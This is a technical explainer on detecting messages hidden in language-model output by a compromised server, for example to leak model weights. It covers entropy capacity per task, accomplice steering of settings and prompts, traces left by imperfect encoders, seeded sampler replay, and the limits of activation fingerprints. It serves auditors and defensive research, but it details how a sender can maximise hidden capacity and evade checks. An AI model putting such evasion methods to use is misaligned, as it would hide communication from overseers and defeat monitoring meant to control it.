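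Filters also reduce the room for a message. Removing the least probable tokens and rescaling the rest never raises the entropy at a position. In the example, removing D lowers the entropy from 1.65 to 1.43 bits at temperature 1. The reduction is larger at temperature 2, from 1.89 to 1.54 bits, because D is more probable there. A top-k filter with $k = 1$ leaves only A and has the same effect as temperature zero.

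These settings help the auditor only if the sender's side can't change them. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an accomplice outside the data centre may control the temperature, the top-k and top-p filters and the request rate, as an ordinary customer often can. The accomplice can then ask for a high temperature, and the auditor has to treat the resulting text as correctly sampled. A provider could cap the temperature, but a low cap would make answers more repetitive for everyone.

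### Measured entropy in different kinds of text

The four-token example uses the same distribution at every position, but some kinds of real text leave little choice at most positions. Code has to follow a syntax and reuse names already defined. A well-known quotation is nearly fixed after its first few words, and a form or data file has its fields in a set order. At most positions in such text, one token has most of the probability, so a sender who picks a different one even occasionally changes the distribution of the chosen tokens.

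Measurements fit this explanation. *WaterMod* (2025), a paper on watermarking, reports lower average entropy per token for mathematical reasoning and code than for continuations of ordinary web text. Lower entropy leaves fewer viable alternative tokens for carrying a watermark or a hidden message. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that as a model reads more of an existing text, a growing share of next tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. This finding concerns text that the models read rather than wrote, but it suggests why passages that repeat earlier material offer little room for a hidden message.

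The most useful figures for a sender's capacity come from Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They took 100 prompts for each of four tasks and generated 100 answers per prompt with each model, using temperature 1 and a top-k of 100. At every position, they computed the entropy of the distribution left after top-k filtering, including the chance that the answer would end there. They report an effective number of choices per token, whose base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits. The table gives this conversion for the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow users' requests.

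| Task | Qwen3-8B (bits per token) | Llama-3.1-8B (bits per token) | Gemma-3-12B (bits per token) | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a story | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 83 to 111 |
| Completing a sentence | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 105 to 171 |
| Mathematics | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 157 to 600 |
| Coding | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 370 to 2,300 |

With Gemma, a sender needs at least 111 tokens of a story, or about 80 English words, to hide a 128-bit key. Hiding the same key in code takes about 2,300 tokens. This second figure is rough because the published number of choices per token is so close to one that rounding matters.

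Total entropy per answer differs even more. Gemma's average coding answer has about 23 bits, so sending the key would take at least six answers. Its average story has about 1,290 bits, enough for ten keys. Qwen's coding answers average 117 bits, slightly too few for one key, and Llama's average 182.

Instruction tuning has considerably reduced the room per token for a message. It lowered Llama's stories from 2.89 bits per token to 1.55, and Gemma's code from 1.38 to 0.06. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) also finds that such training reduces the effective number of choices, typically by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the number can fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits to 0.3. In the paper's comparison of Llama models, this training affected the number of choices more than model size did. That is some reason to expect low figures from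 larger models too, although Cheng and colleagues measured no models above 12 billion parameters.

But tuned models often write longer answers, which can offset the drop in entropy per token. For Gemma's stories, the total entropy per answer rose by 29% after tuning. Each answer could therefore hold a longer message, though an auditor who looked only at the entropy per token would conclude that tuning had made the answers safer.

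Realistic settings lower the figures further. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, Yang and colleagues found between 1.23 and 1.31 effective choices per token for four tuned models. This is 0.30 to 0.39 bits per token, so a 128-bit message needs roughly 330 to 430 tokens. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning were at the lower end of this range, but their longer outputs give a sender many positions to use.

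### Steering the conversation

An average over ordinary traffic can badly underestimate what a sender can hide, because the sender does not have to use ordinary traffic. If 95% of a server's tokens are code and 5% are stories, Gemma's entropies from the table give an average of 0.11 bits per token. If an accomplice asks only for stories, the sender has 1.15 bits per token, about ten times as much.

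Other requests can raise the entropy further. If an accomplice asks for a list of random digits and the model picks each digit with equal probability, each one has 3.3 bits of entropy, so 39 digits can carry 128 bits. Real models pick digits less evenly, but such requests are easy to make and have innocent uses. The standardised score does not prevent this, because it already adjusts for the entropy at each position.

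Yang and colleagues show that context can raise entropy even in the middle of a text. They replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The effective number of choices rose sharply at the replacement, then fell as the model wrote more. Unexpected messages from a simulated environment, such as news that part of a plan had failed, had a similar effect. The rise was smaller in heavily tuned models. An accomplice who can write part of the context could use the same effect to increase a model's entropy, though Yang and colleagues were not studying steganography.

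Yang and colleagues also find that entropy often declines as an answer goes on, which may limit the extra room for a message in a long answer. Cheng and colleagues compared whole answers to the same prompt and found that, in mathematics and coding, longer answers from tuned models tended to have more entropy per token than shorter ones. For stories, the relation was weak. A sender can avoid a decline by starting a new conversation, so limiting the length of each answer would achieve little unless the auditor also limits the number of answers.

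The total entropy over all the text that one customer or one server produces is a better measure than the average. The auditor can add up $H_t$ from the same computation that gives the surprisal. The total doesn't show whether a message is present, but it estimates how large a message a perfect encoder could have hidden. At 1.15 bits per token, such an encoder could hide a 128-bit key in one paragraph of a story, but it would need about 7 trillion tokens to hide a 1-terabyte copy of a model's weights, which is 8 trillion bits. If a data centre sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, at about 4 bytes per token, that is about 28 days of its entire output.

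Rinberg and colleagues do not establish how much an adversary could gain by searching for the best prompts and settings. The published averages come from ordinary benchmark tasks, so they describe what is available to a sender who does not do this search.

### Traces left by imperfect encoders

One objection is that real encoders do not meet the conditions of the theorems. Hopper and colleagues assume a source that supplies perfect, independent samples of innocent communication, and they call this assumption the "weakest point" of their constructions. They warn that if the source is a person, a real warden could exploit that person's inability to give independent samples. A language model comes much closer to meeting the assumption, because its sampler can draw independently from the same context and its probabilities are available as numbers. But an encoder still has to use those probabilities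 on a real computer and send the result as text, and both steps can leave traces.

Rounding is one source of error. Suppose an encoder uses A 1% too often, at 50.5% instead of 50%, and each of the other three tokens 1% too rarely. For errors this small, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the honest probability and $q_i$ the encoder's. This gives about 0.00007 bits per token, so an auditor who wants to catch 95% of messages with 1% false alarms needs at least 58,000 tokens. Because the error enters as a square, an encoder that is ten times as precise forces the auditor to collect 100 times as much text, or 5.8 million tokens. Tokens that the encoder can never produce leave a clearer trace, as with the rare tokens that vanish through rounding, but more precise arithmetic reduces that error too.

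Tokenisation causes a different problem, because the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "unlock" as one token or as "un" followed by "lock". If the sender transmits plain text, the receiver's software normally restores only the standard split, and a message that depended on another split becomes unreadable. An encoder can prevent this by avoiding such combinations, but ordinary sampling produces them now and then, so their absence is evidence of a hidden message. An encoder that doesn't avoid them may produce unusual splits too often. An auditor who logs the tokens can check for either pattern. An auditor with only the plain text also has to guess the split, and a wrong guess can make text with no hidden message look improbable.

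Reusing a key can also expose a sender. Cachin's definition has to apply to everything the auditor collects, taken together. A method can produce a perfect distribution for each text and still repeat choices across texts if the sender reuses its secret randomness. An auditor could notice this repetition by comparing several answers to the same prompt, but not by scoring each answer separately.

The timing of the output may also matter. Hopper and colleagues include the time of every bit in their definition of a channel, so their guarantee requires the encoder to match the timing of honest communication as well as its content. An encoder that pauses longer before some tokens violates that requirement even if every token has the right probability, and a score based on token probabilities can't detect the delay.

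Checks for these traces take little compute and may catch careless senders. But each check depends on a particular flaw, and a sender who knows about the check can correct the flaw or test a text before sending it. A detector trained on today's encoders may miss one that rounds more precisely or handles tokens differently. Some flaws are also too small to find in practice, because they shift the scores by less than the scores already vary between machines that aren't hiding a message.

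## How does replaying the sampler with a known seed work?

The scores described so far can't detect an encoder that matches the honest probabilities, because they measure only how often tokens of each probability appear. But the encoder can't send the sampler's exact token at every position, because that would leave it no choices with which to convey a message. An auditor who knows the seed can recompute the sampler's draws and look for tokens that don't match.

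### From a seed to a token

Both common samplers use random numbers that depend only on the seed and the token's position. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues describe, a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) computes each number from these two inputs. The rest of the sampling is ordinary arithmetic, so the same seed, position and set of probabilities always produce the same token.

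Inverse-transform sampling needs one number $u$ per position and picks the first token whose running total of probabilities exceeds $u$. In the four-token example the running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1, so a $u$ of 0.62 gives B, as before. Ollama and Hugging Face's software sample this way.

Gumbel-max sampling needs one number per candidate token. The sampler converts each uniform number $U_i$ into noise from the Gumbel distribution, adds the noise to the natural logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

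$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i)$$

Suppose that the seed gives noise of 0.2, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3 for the four tokens.

| Token | Log probability | Noise | Total | Distance behind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.39 |
| B | −1.20 | 1.1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| C | −1.90 | 0.4 | −1.50 | 1.39 |
| D | −3.00 | −0.3 | −3.30 | 3.19 |

B wins again, although A is more probable, because B received more noise.

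This procedure picks each token with the right probability. To see why, let $E_i = -\ln U_i$, which is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The total for token $i$ is then $\ln(p_i/E_i)$, so the token with the highest total is the one with the smallest $E_i/p_i$, as in a race where token $i$ finishes at time $E_i/p_i$. Each token's chance of finishing first is proportional to $p_i$, and it equals $p_i$ because the probabilities add up to 1. With the noise in the table, the finishing times are 1.64, 1.11, 4.47 and 27.0, so B finishes first. The inference engine vLLM uses this method and generates the waiting times directly.

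The sampler has to add the noise to the logarithms of the probabilities. If it added the noise to the plain probabilities, it would pick D about 20% of the time instead of 5%. Rinberg and colleagues include the logarithm in their description but leave it out of their printed algorithm.

The sampler can use logits instead of probabilities. At temperature $T$, $\ln p_i$ differs from $z_i/T$ by the same amount for every token, so adding the noise $g_i$ to $z_i/T$ selects the same token. Adding $T g_i$ to $z_i$ does too, and auditors use this form below.

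Both samplers pick B in this example, but they can pick different tokens even with the same seed and probabilities, so the auditor has to know which sampler the server used. Replaying with the wrong sampler produces as many mismatches as replaying with the wrong seed.

### Checking every position in one pass

If you generate an answer again with the same seed and compare the two texts, the comparison is useful only up to the first difference. Suppose honest sampling would have given "The train arrives at noon", but the sender replaced "at" with "before" and the answer continued "before lunch". The regenerated text still has "at noon". After the replaced word, the model is predicting tokens from different contexts in the two texts, so further mismatches provide no evidence. Even an honest answer could fail this comparison if rounding changed one token near the beginning.

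The auditor avoids the problem by always using the tokens that were actually sent as context. To check the token after "before", the auditor computes the model's probabilities given "The train arrives before" and applies the seeded draw for that position. If the server sampled that token correctly, it matches the auditor's result even if earlier tokens were altered. Each deliberately chosen token therefore causes at most one mismatch, so the number of mismatches reflects the number of altered tokens.

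This method is also fast. A language model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can process existing text all at once, because the probabilities at each position depend only on the tokens before it. One forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the logits at every position, and the auditor can then repeat all the draws in parallel. According to Rinberg and colleagues, hardware is typically 3 to 5 times less efficient when generating short texts than when processing existing ones, and the gap grows for longer texts.

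An auditor can replay the sampler after the model has responded to the user. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* emphasises that Karvonen and colleagues' method can verify any logged request later. The log has to include the seed, unless the temperature was zero.

### Exact match and the replay margin

The simplest score is exact match, the share of positions where the replayed token matches the one sent. Even an honest replay can produce mismatches, because small numerical differences can change which of two close candidates is chosen. Auditors therefore have to allow for some mismatches unless they can reproduce the original rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a software simulation of graphics processors can reproduce their rounding exactly. An auditor with such a simulation could treat every mismatch as a departure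 from the specification.

Exact match makes this difficult because it counts all mismatches equally. In the example, A and C would each count as one mismatch. But a fairly small error in the scores could put A ahead of B, whereas C would need a much larger one.

The replay margin measures this difference. If $t^*$ is the token sent and $F$ is the set of tokens that survive the filters,

$$\Delta = \max_{i \in F}\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

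The margin is zero if the replay selects the token that was sent. In the example, the margin is 0.39 for A, 1.39 for C and 3.19 for D. Karvonen and colleagues set the margin to infinity if the auditor's filters remove the token, because the sampler could not then have selected it with any noise.

At temperature zero, the noise terms disappear and the margin is the distance between the highest logit and the logit of the token sent.

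A single infinite margin would make the average for a whole text infinite, and a few very large ones could dominate it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore clip the margins. They choose a high percentile of the margins in honest text, such as the 99.9th, and reduce every larger margin to that value. The best percentile depends on the fault. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 99.9th percentile is about 0.12 and the 99.999th is about 4.3. If the auditor clips at 0.12, a margin of 4 counts no more than a margin of 0.12. This works well for 4-bit weights, which cause many moderate departures. Clipping at 4.3 works better for a fault that changes a few tokens drastically, because large margins then still count for more than small ones. In these experiments, a good choice of percentile could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

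### Estimating the chance of an honest mismatch

A margin of 0.39 means little until the auditor knows how much honest scores vary. Rinberg and colleagues include this variation in a quantity they call the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, or FSSL. They treat the probabilities computed by an honest server as one draw from a range $\mathcal{P}$ of slightly different results. For a token $t$ and seed $s$,

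$$\mathrm{FSSL}(t \mid s) = \Pr_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\mathrm{Sample}(p, s) = t\big]$$

The FSSL is the chance that an honest run with this seed produces this token. If computers gave identical results every time, the FSSL would be 1 for the token the replay produces and 0 for all others.

An auditor could measure the FSSL by running the model many times for every text, but that would take a lot of computation. Rinberg and colleagues instead assume that the numerical errors follow a simple distribution, by default a normal one, and estimate the FSSL from a single run.

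For Gumbel-max sampling, the algorithm estimates how often the sent token would have the highest score if an independent random error were added to each token's noisy score. It draws an error for the sent token and multiplies the probabilities that each of the other top-scoring tokens stays below it. It then averages this product over many draws, counting a draw as zero if the sent token falls below the filter cutoff. If the errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, the FSSL is 0.92 for B, 0.08 for A, and below one in a million for C.

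Karvonen and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs only the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}(t^*) = \ln \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the errors. Even a perfect match gets $\ln 0.5$, so this is a score rather than a true log probability. Karvonen and colleagues found that such variants improved only modestly on the plain margin, mostly for rare bugs, and kept the margin as their default.

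Inverse-transform sampling has no noisy scores to compare, so the auditor uses the position of $u$ on the line. Numerical errors move the boundaries between tokens slightly. Both papers approximate this by leaving the boundaries fixed and spreading $u$ out into a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then measure how much of that distribution lies within the interval of the token sent:

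$$m(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{C_t - u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{C_{t-1} - u}{\sigma}\right)$$

$C_{t-1}$ and $C_t$ are the running totals at the start and end of the token's interval. The interval score is the logarithm of $m(t)$, with a tiny constant added to $m(t)$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If $u$ is 0.62 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, nearly all of the distribution lies within B's interval. A's interval, which is below 0.50, contains 0.8% of it, and C's contains 0.016%.

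The table compares the scores for the example. The last two columns depend on the assumed error sizes, which are only illustrative.

| Token sent | Surprisal (bits) | Exact match | Replay margin | FSSL, Gumbel-max | FSSL, inverse transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | No | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| B | 1.74 | Yes | 0 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| C | 2.74 | No | 1.39 | Below 0.000001 | 0.00016 |
| D | 4.32 | No | 3.19 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

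C's surprisal is ordinary, but C is very unlikely with this seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one honest token in 1,000 had a margin as large as C's. A has the lowest surprisal of the four tokens, but it is also suspicious with this seed because its margin of 0.39 is above the 99.9th percentile of honest margins in the same tests.

For samplers with no convenient formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simulation in which the auditor runs the sampler perhaps 1,000 times with the same seed, adding new random errors to the logits each time, and counts how often it picks the token that was sent. This works with any sampler, but 1,000 trials can't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

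Rinberg and colleagues flag a token if its estimated FSSL falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using honest traffic instead of taking the estimates literally, and the measured margins support this choice. About one honest Llama token in 10,000 has a margin above 1.6 to 1.9, depending on the hardware. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, margins that large would practically never occur. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the most suspicious score possible.

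### Tests with wrong seeds, altered weights and random picks

Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on the same texts they used to test cross-entropy. They generated these texts from prompts in the UltraChat dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. Each configuration produced roughly a million tokens, but the published score tables cover between 380,000 and 810,000 of them.

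Every text was replayed under the reference configuration. Half of the token scores were used to choose how to clip the scores and to train a simple classifier, and the other half were used to test it. The classifier's input was the average score of a random batch of 1 to 10,000 tokens. Because a batch could combine tokens from many answers, the results show how well replay detects a faulty server, but not whether it can identify a single altered answer among many unaltered ones.

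The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The margins exclude tokens removed by the auditor's filters.

| Configuration | Exact match | Average margin | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, various hardware | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 5.58 | 8.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.69 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature lowered to 0.89 | 93% | 0.05 | 1.23 | 3.12 |
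| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1% of tokens picked at random from the top 2 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| 1% of tokens picked at random from the top 32 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

The wrong-seed case is relevant to hidden messages. An encoder that preserves the distribution sends tokens with the right probabilities, but its secret key determines them instead of the recorded seed. To an auditor without that key, its text looks exactly like honest text sampled with a different seed. Replay can detect this mismatch, though cross-entropy can't. With the wrong seed, 76% of the tokens still match the replay, because at most positions one token is so probable that almost any seed selects it.

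The next table shows how many tokens replay needed for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores are AUROCs computed only over false-alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

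One or two paragraphs of text are therefore enough to detect a sender who replaces every draw. For 4-bit weights, Karvonen and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, both in the original paper and in the 2026 abstract. AUROC summarizes performance across all false-alarm rates, so an auditor who can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs more text, as the table shows.

Lowering the temperature kept cross-entropy from detecting the 4-bit weights, but it raises the average replay margin on Llama from 0.04 to 0.05, because both the weights and the temperature now differ from the specification.

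A slightly wrong temperature is harder to detect. Suppose that the server samples at 1.1 and the auditor replays at 1.0. If the server picks $t^*$, then $z_{t^*} + 1.1\,g_{t^*}$ is at least as large as the corresponding total for any other token $i$. Rearranging this gives

$$(z_i + g_i) - (z_{t^*} + g_{t^*}) \le 0.1\,(g_{t^*} - g_i)$$

so the margin can be at most a tenth of the difference between the two tokens' noise. This difference is rarely more than about 5, and only one margin in 10,000 exceeds 0.45. The mismatches are more frequent than in honest text, but each is small, which helps explain why the average margin missed this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

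The random picks again stand in for a sender who makes occasional deliberate choices. At the 99th percentile, the margins in text with random picks are as small as in honest text, because about 99% of the tokens are honest. The difference appears only at higher percentiles and among tokens that the filters should have removed. When the picks come from the top 2 tokens, about half of them match the correct token by chance, so only about one token in 200 differs from the correct one.

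For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect either version of this fault almost perfectly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average missed the picks from the top 2. Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, which removed the ordinary honest variation, and averaged the rest. This detected the fault perfectly with 10,000 tokens, in which a sender who hid one bit in each pick could have sent about 100 bits.

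A more careful sender would choose only one token in 100 and give each chosen token the same probability it would have under honest sampling. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, but their Llama results allow a rough estimate. About 24% of the chosen tokens would differ from the replay, adding 0.23 percentage points to the mismatch rate. With exact match, the expected excess of mismatches would reach three standard deviations after about 10,000 tokens. The same calculation with the average margin gives about 550 tokens. That figure is too optimistic, because a text of that length contains only five or six chosen tokens and a single outlier in honest text could have the same effect. Still, it suggests that the margin is much better than exact match for detecting sparse messages.

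Karvonen and colleagues also used replay to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, so they needed no seeds or help from the providers, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each service. Groq's score was close to that of an unaltered model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. At least Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatched prompt can thus produce a large margin even when nothing has been done to the tokens.

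### Why fingerprints of the computation are not enough

Other checks compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally before its logits. The server records a short fingerprint of these numbers while it generates the text. The auditor later runs a trusted copy of the model over the same text and checks that the resulting fingerprint matches the server's within a tolerance.

Full activations would take up too much space, so the methods differ mainly in how they compress them. Ong et al. (2025), in *TOPLOC*, encode them as a polynomial, which needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens instead of about 262,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the method keeps only the largest activations of the final hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that the server and the auditor share. This reduces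 several thousand numbers to as few as two or eight, while approximately preserving the distances between different sets of activations. The score is the distance between the two fingerprints:

$$d = \lVert P a - P \hat a \rVert_2$$

where $\hat a$ is the auditor's own result. For the same accuracy, Activation-DiFR needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens than replay to detect a wrong model, because activations change even when the token stays the same. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR, which doesn't need the sampling seed, detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 using only two tokens.

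An auditor can't tell from a fingerprint of the model's activations how the server chose a token. The server can run the correct model, replace a token that the sampler drew, and continue generating from the replacement. The activations still match the text that was sent, so the auditor's copy of the model reproduces them. Rinberg and colleagues note that a server could also write arbitrary text first and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

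The experiments confirm this limit. With 16 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR scored 0.51 at detecting a wrong seed at false-alarm rates below 1%, which is close to guessing. A cryptographic proof could in principle cover the sampler as well as the model, but Rinberg and colleagues report that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size.

Fingerprints can still help an auditor interpret a failed replay. If the fingerprints differ, a cheaper model or another fault in the computation may have caused the token mismatches. If they match and the replay still fails by more than honest variation allows, the more likely cause is the sampler, its settings, the recorded seed, or a deliberate choice of tokens.

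## What makes an honest replay disagree?

A failed replay counts as evidence only if the auditor knows how often a correct server would also fail. Even with the right model, seed and settings, the auditor's logits rarely match the server's exactly. Rounding, batching, hardware and software cause small differences between honest runs, which are called benign nondeterminism. Most of these differences leave the token unchanged. How often they change it depends on the size of the difference, the temperature and how close the leading candidates are.

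### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and every layer passes its rounding errors on to the next.

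Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changing order to the server's load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get slightly different logits if the number of other requests has changed. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order changes because graphics processors (GPUs) run many cores at once and add results as the cores finish. A typical model's forward pass doesn't use atomic adds, the operations that depend on finishing order, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice computes exactly the same numbers.

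Standard software may also group the sums differently during replay, because the server generated the text one token at a time and the auditor processes it in one pass. The grouping can change too when a server splits a long prompt into chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier request with the same opening.

An honest replay can disagree with the original run if it uses a different type of GPU, serving program, or number of GPUs. Each type of GPU has its own instructions for multiplying matrices, and different serving programs use different routines on the same GPU. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs each compute part of a matrix multiplication and then combine their partial results, so the number of GPUs affects the order of addition.

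The size of the errors depends on numerical precision. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size on a GPU altered those numbers by at most about 0.0000001 in 32-bit precision and 0.0001 in 16-bit precision, while repeated runs were identical. One 8-bit method produced changes of up to 0.03 because it chose its rounding scale according to the other inputs in the batch. These figures don't give the size of errors in logits, but they show how quickly errors grow as precision falls. Vincent Schmalbach, summarising a NeurIPS study of four language models at temperature zero, similarly reports nearly identical results across 12 hardware and batch setups in 32-bit precision, and the most variation in bf16, a common 16-bit format. Serving models in 32-bit precision would therefore help, but it doubles the memory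 they need.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. In each layer, a small router scores the experts, which are separate blocks of the network, and sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the logits may change by much more than the original error. Some systems also limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process, so other users' requests can affect the routing directly.

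### How a small error changes a token

A changed logit causes a disagreement only if it changes which token is selected. The following estimate of how often this happens is calculated from the sampling rule, not taken from a published measurement.

Suppose that only tokens A and B are plausible, and let $d = z_A - z_B$ be the gap between their logits. Gumbel-max sampling, which picks the token with the highest noisy score, chooses A when

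$$d + T(g_A - g_B) > 0$$

The difference between two independent Gumbel noise values has a logistic distribution. This gives A a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, the same as the softmax formula does. Now suppose that the auditor's logit gap differs from the server's by a small error $\varepsilon$. The two runs disagree only if $g_A - g_B$ falls between $-d/T$ and $-(d+\varepsilon)/T$. This interval has a width of $|\varepsilon|/T$, and the density of the logistic distribution there is about $p(1-p)$, so

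$$\text{flip rate} \approx p(1-p)\,\frac{|\varepsilon|}{T}$$

With an error of 0.01 at temperature 1, the token flips about one time in 400 if A and B are equally probable, and about one time in 10,000 if A has a probability of 0.99. Honest mismatches should therefore occur mostly where the probability is spread over several tokens, and rarely in code or familiar quotations.

When there are only two tokens, inverse-transform sampling gives the same rate, because the error moves the boundary between them by $p(1-p)\varepsilon/T$. With more tokens the samplers differ, because in inverse-transform sampling each boundary on the line depends on the probabilities of all the tokens before it. Rounding can therefore replace the sent token with its neighbour, however improbable that neighbour is.

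For Gumbel-max sampling with many tokens, adding up the rates for every pair gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| \approx \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{T}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in the logit of token $i$ and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average error in the gap between two tokens. In the four-token example at temperature 1, an average error of 0.01 gives one flip in about 315 tokens.

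### Temperature zero

An honest replay can disagree even at temperature zero, where the sampler adds no noise. If the top two logits are closer together than the rounding error, rounding can reverse their order. The table gives the flip rate for two tokens when the error in the gap between their logits is 0.01 and is equally likely to favour either token.

| Gap between the two logits | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
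|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,000 per 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

At temperature zero, flips are impossible at most positions and very common at a few. Raising the temperature spreads them across more positions, because the sampling noise can bring two tokens with a gap of 3 close enough together for rounding to decide between them. The noise also usually separates two tokens that started out almost equal.

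The overall flip rate at temperature zero therefore depends on how often the top two logits nearly tie. Suppose the gap between them is below 0.1 at one position in 50, and these gaps are evenly spread between 0 and 0.1. The gap is then below 0.01 at one position in 500, and half of those positions flip, so the overall rate is one in 1,000.

Temperature also affects how an auditor sets thresholds. The replay margin is measured in logits, so a rounding error of 0.01 changes it by about 0.01 at any temperature. Karvonen and colleagues note that this makes scores easy to compare across temperatures. With inverse-transform sampling, the errors affect probabilities rather than logits, so the auditor may have to adjust the assumed error size when the temperature changes.

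### Measurements of repeated generation

Thinking Machines Lab used the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to generate 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at temperature zero with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large mixture-of-experts model. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An auditor who regenerated answers and compared the whole texts would therefore find a difference in at least 92% of pairs of honestly generated answers.

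The individual tokens were much more stable than this suggests. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, which begins Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Two randomly chosen answers would disagree at that position about 1.6% of the time. A seeded replay uses the sent tokens as context, so differences that arise after two answers have split don't affect it.

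To see where such splits occur, Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the responses in a prefix tree. Each node is a distinct opening sequence of tokens, and a node forks if responses with that opening continue with different tokens. About 5% of the nodes forked, nearly all into two branches. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, only 0.2% forked. They attribute much of the difference to the hosted service's varying load and distributed hardware. That seems plausible, but the two experiments also used different models.

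The share of forking nodes differs from the chance that an honest token fails a replay, because each node counts once whether all 1,000 responses pass through it or only one does. A node with a single response cannot fork. A node also counts as a fork whether one response in 1,000 departs or the responses split evenly. Collecting more responses makes forks easier to find even if the flip rate stays the same. At a flip rate of one in 400, for example, a node visited by 1,000 responses has about a 92% chance of showing a fork.

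### Measured rates of token agreement

Karvonen and colleagues report overall that more than 98% of tokens match in their replay tests. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B matched at about 99% of positions on every honest setup. The published standard deviations allow a slightly more precise estimate for Llama of 0.6% to 0.8% mismatches.

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the errors in the logits. When the server used the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens still matched. Two independent draws agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, so this sum averages about 0.76, and the formula for many tokens gives a flip rate of about 0.12 times the average gap error. That error would have to be about 0.05 to 0.07 to produce the observed mismatches. This is plausible for bf16, the format used in these experiments, because its values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

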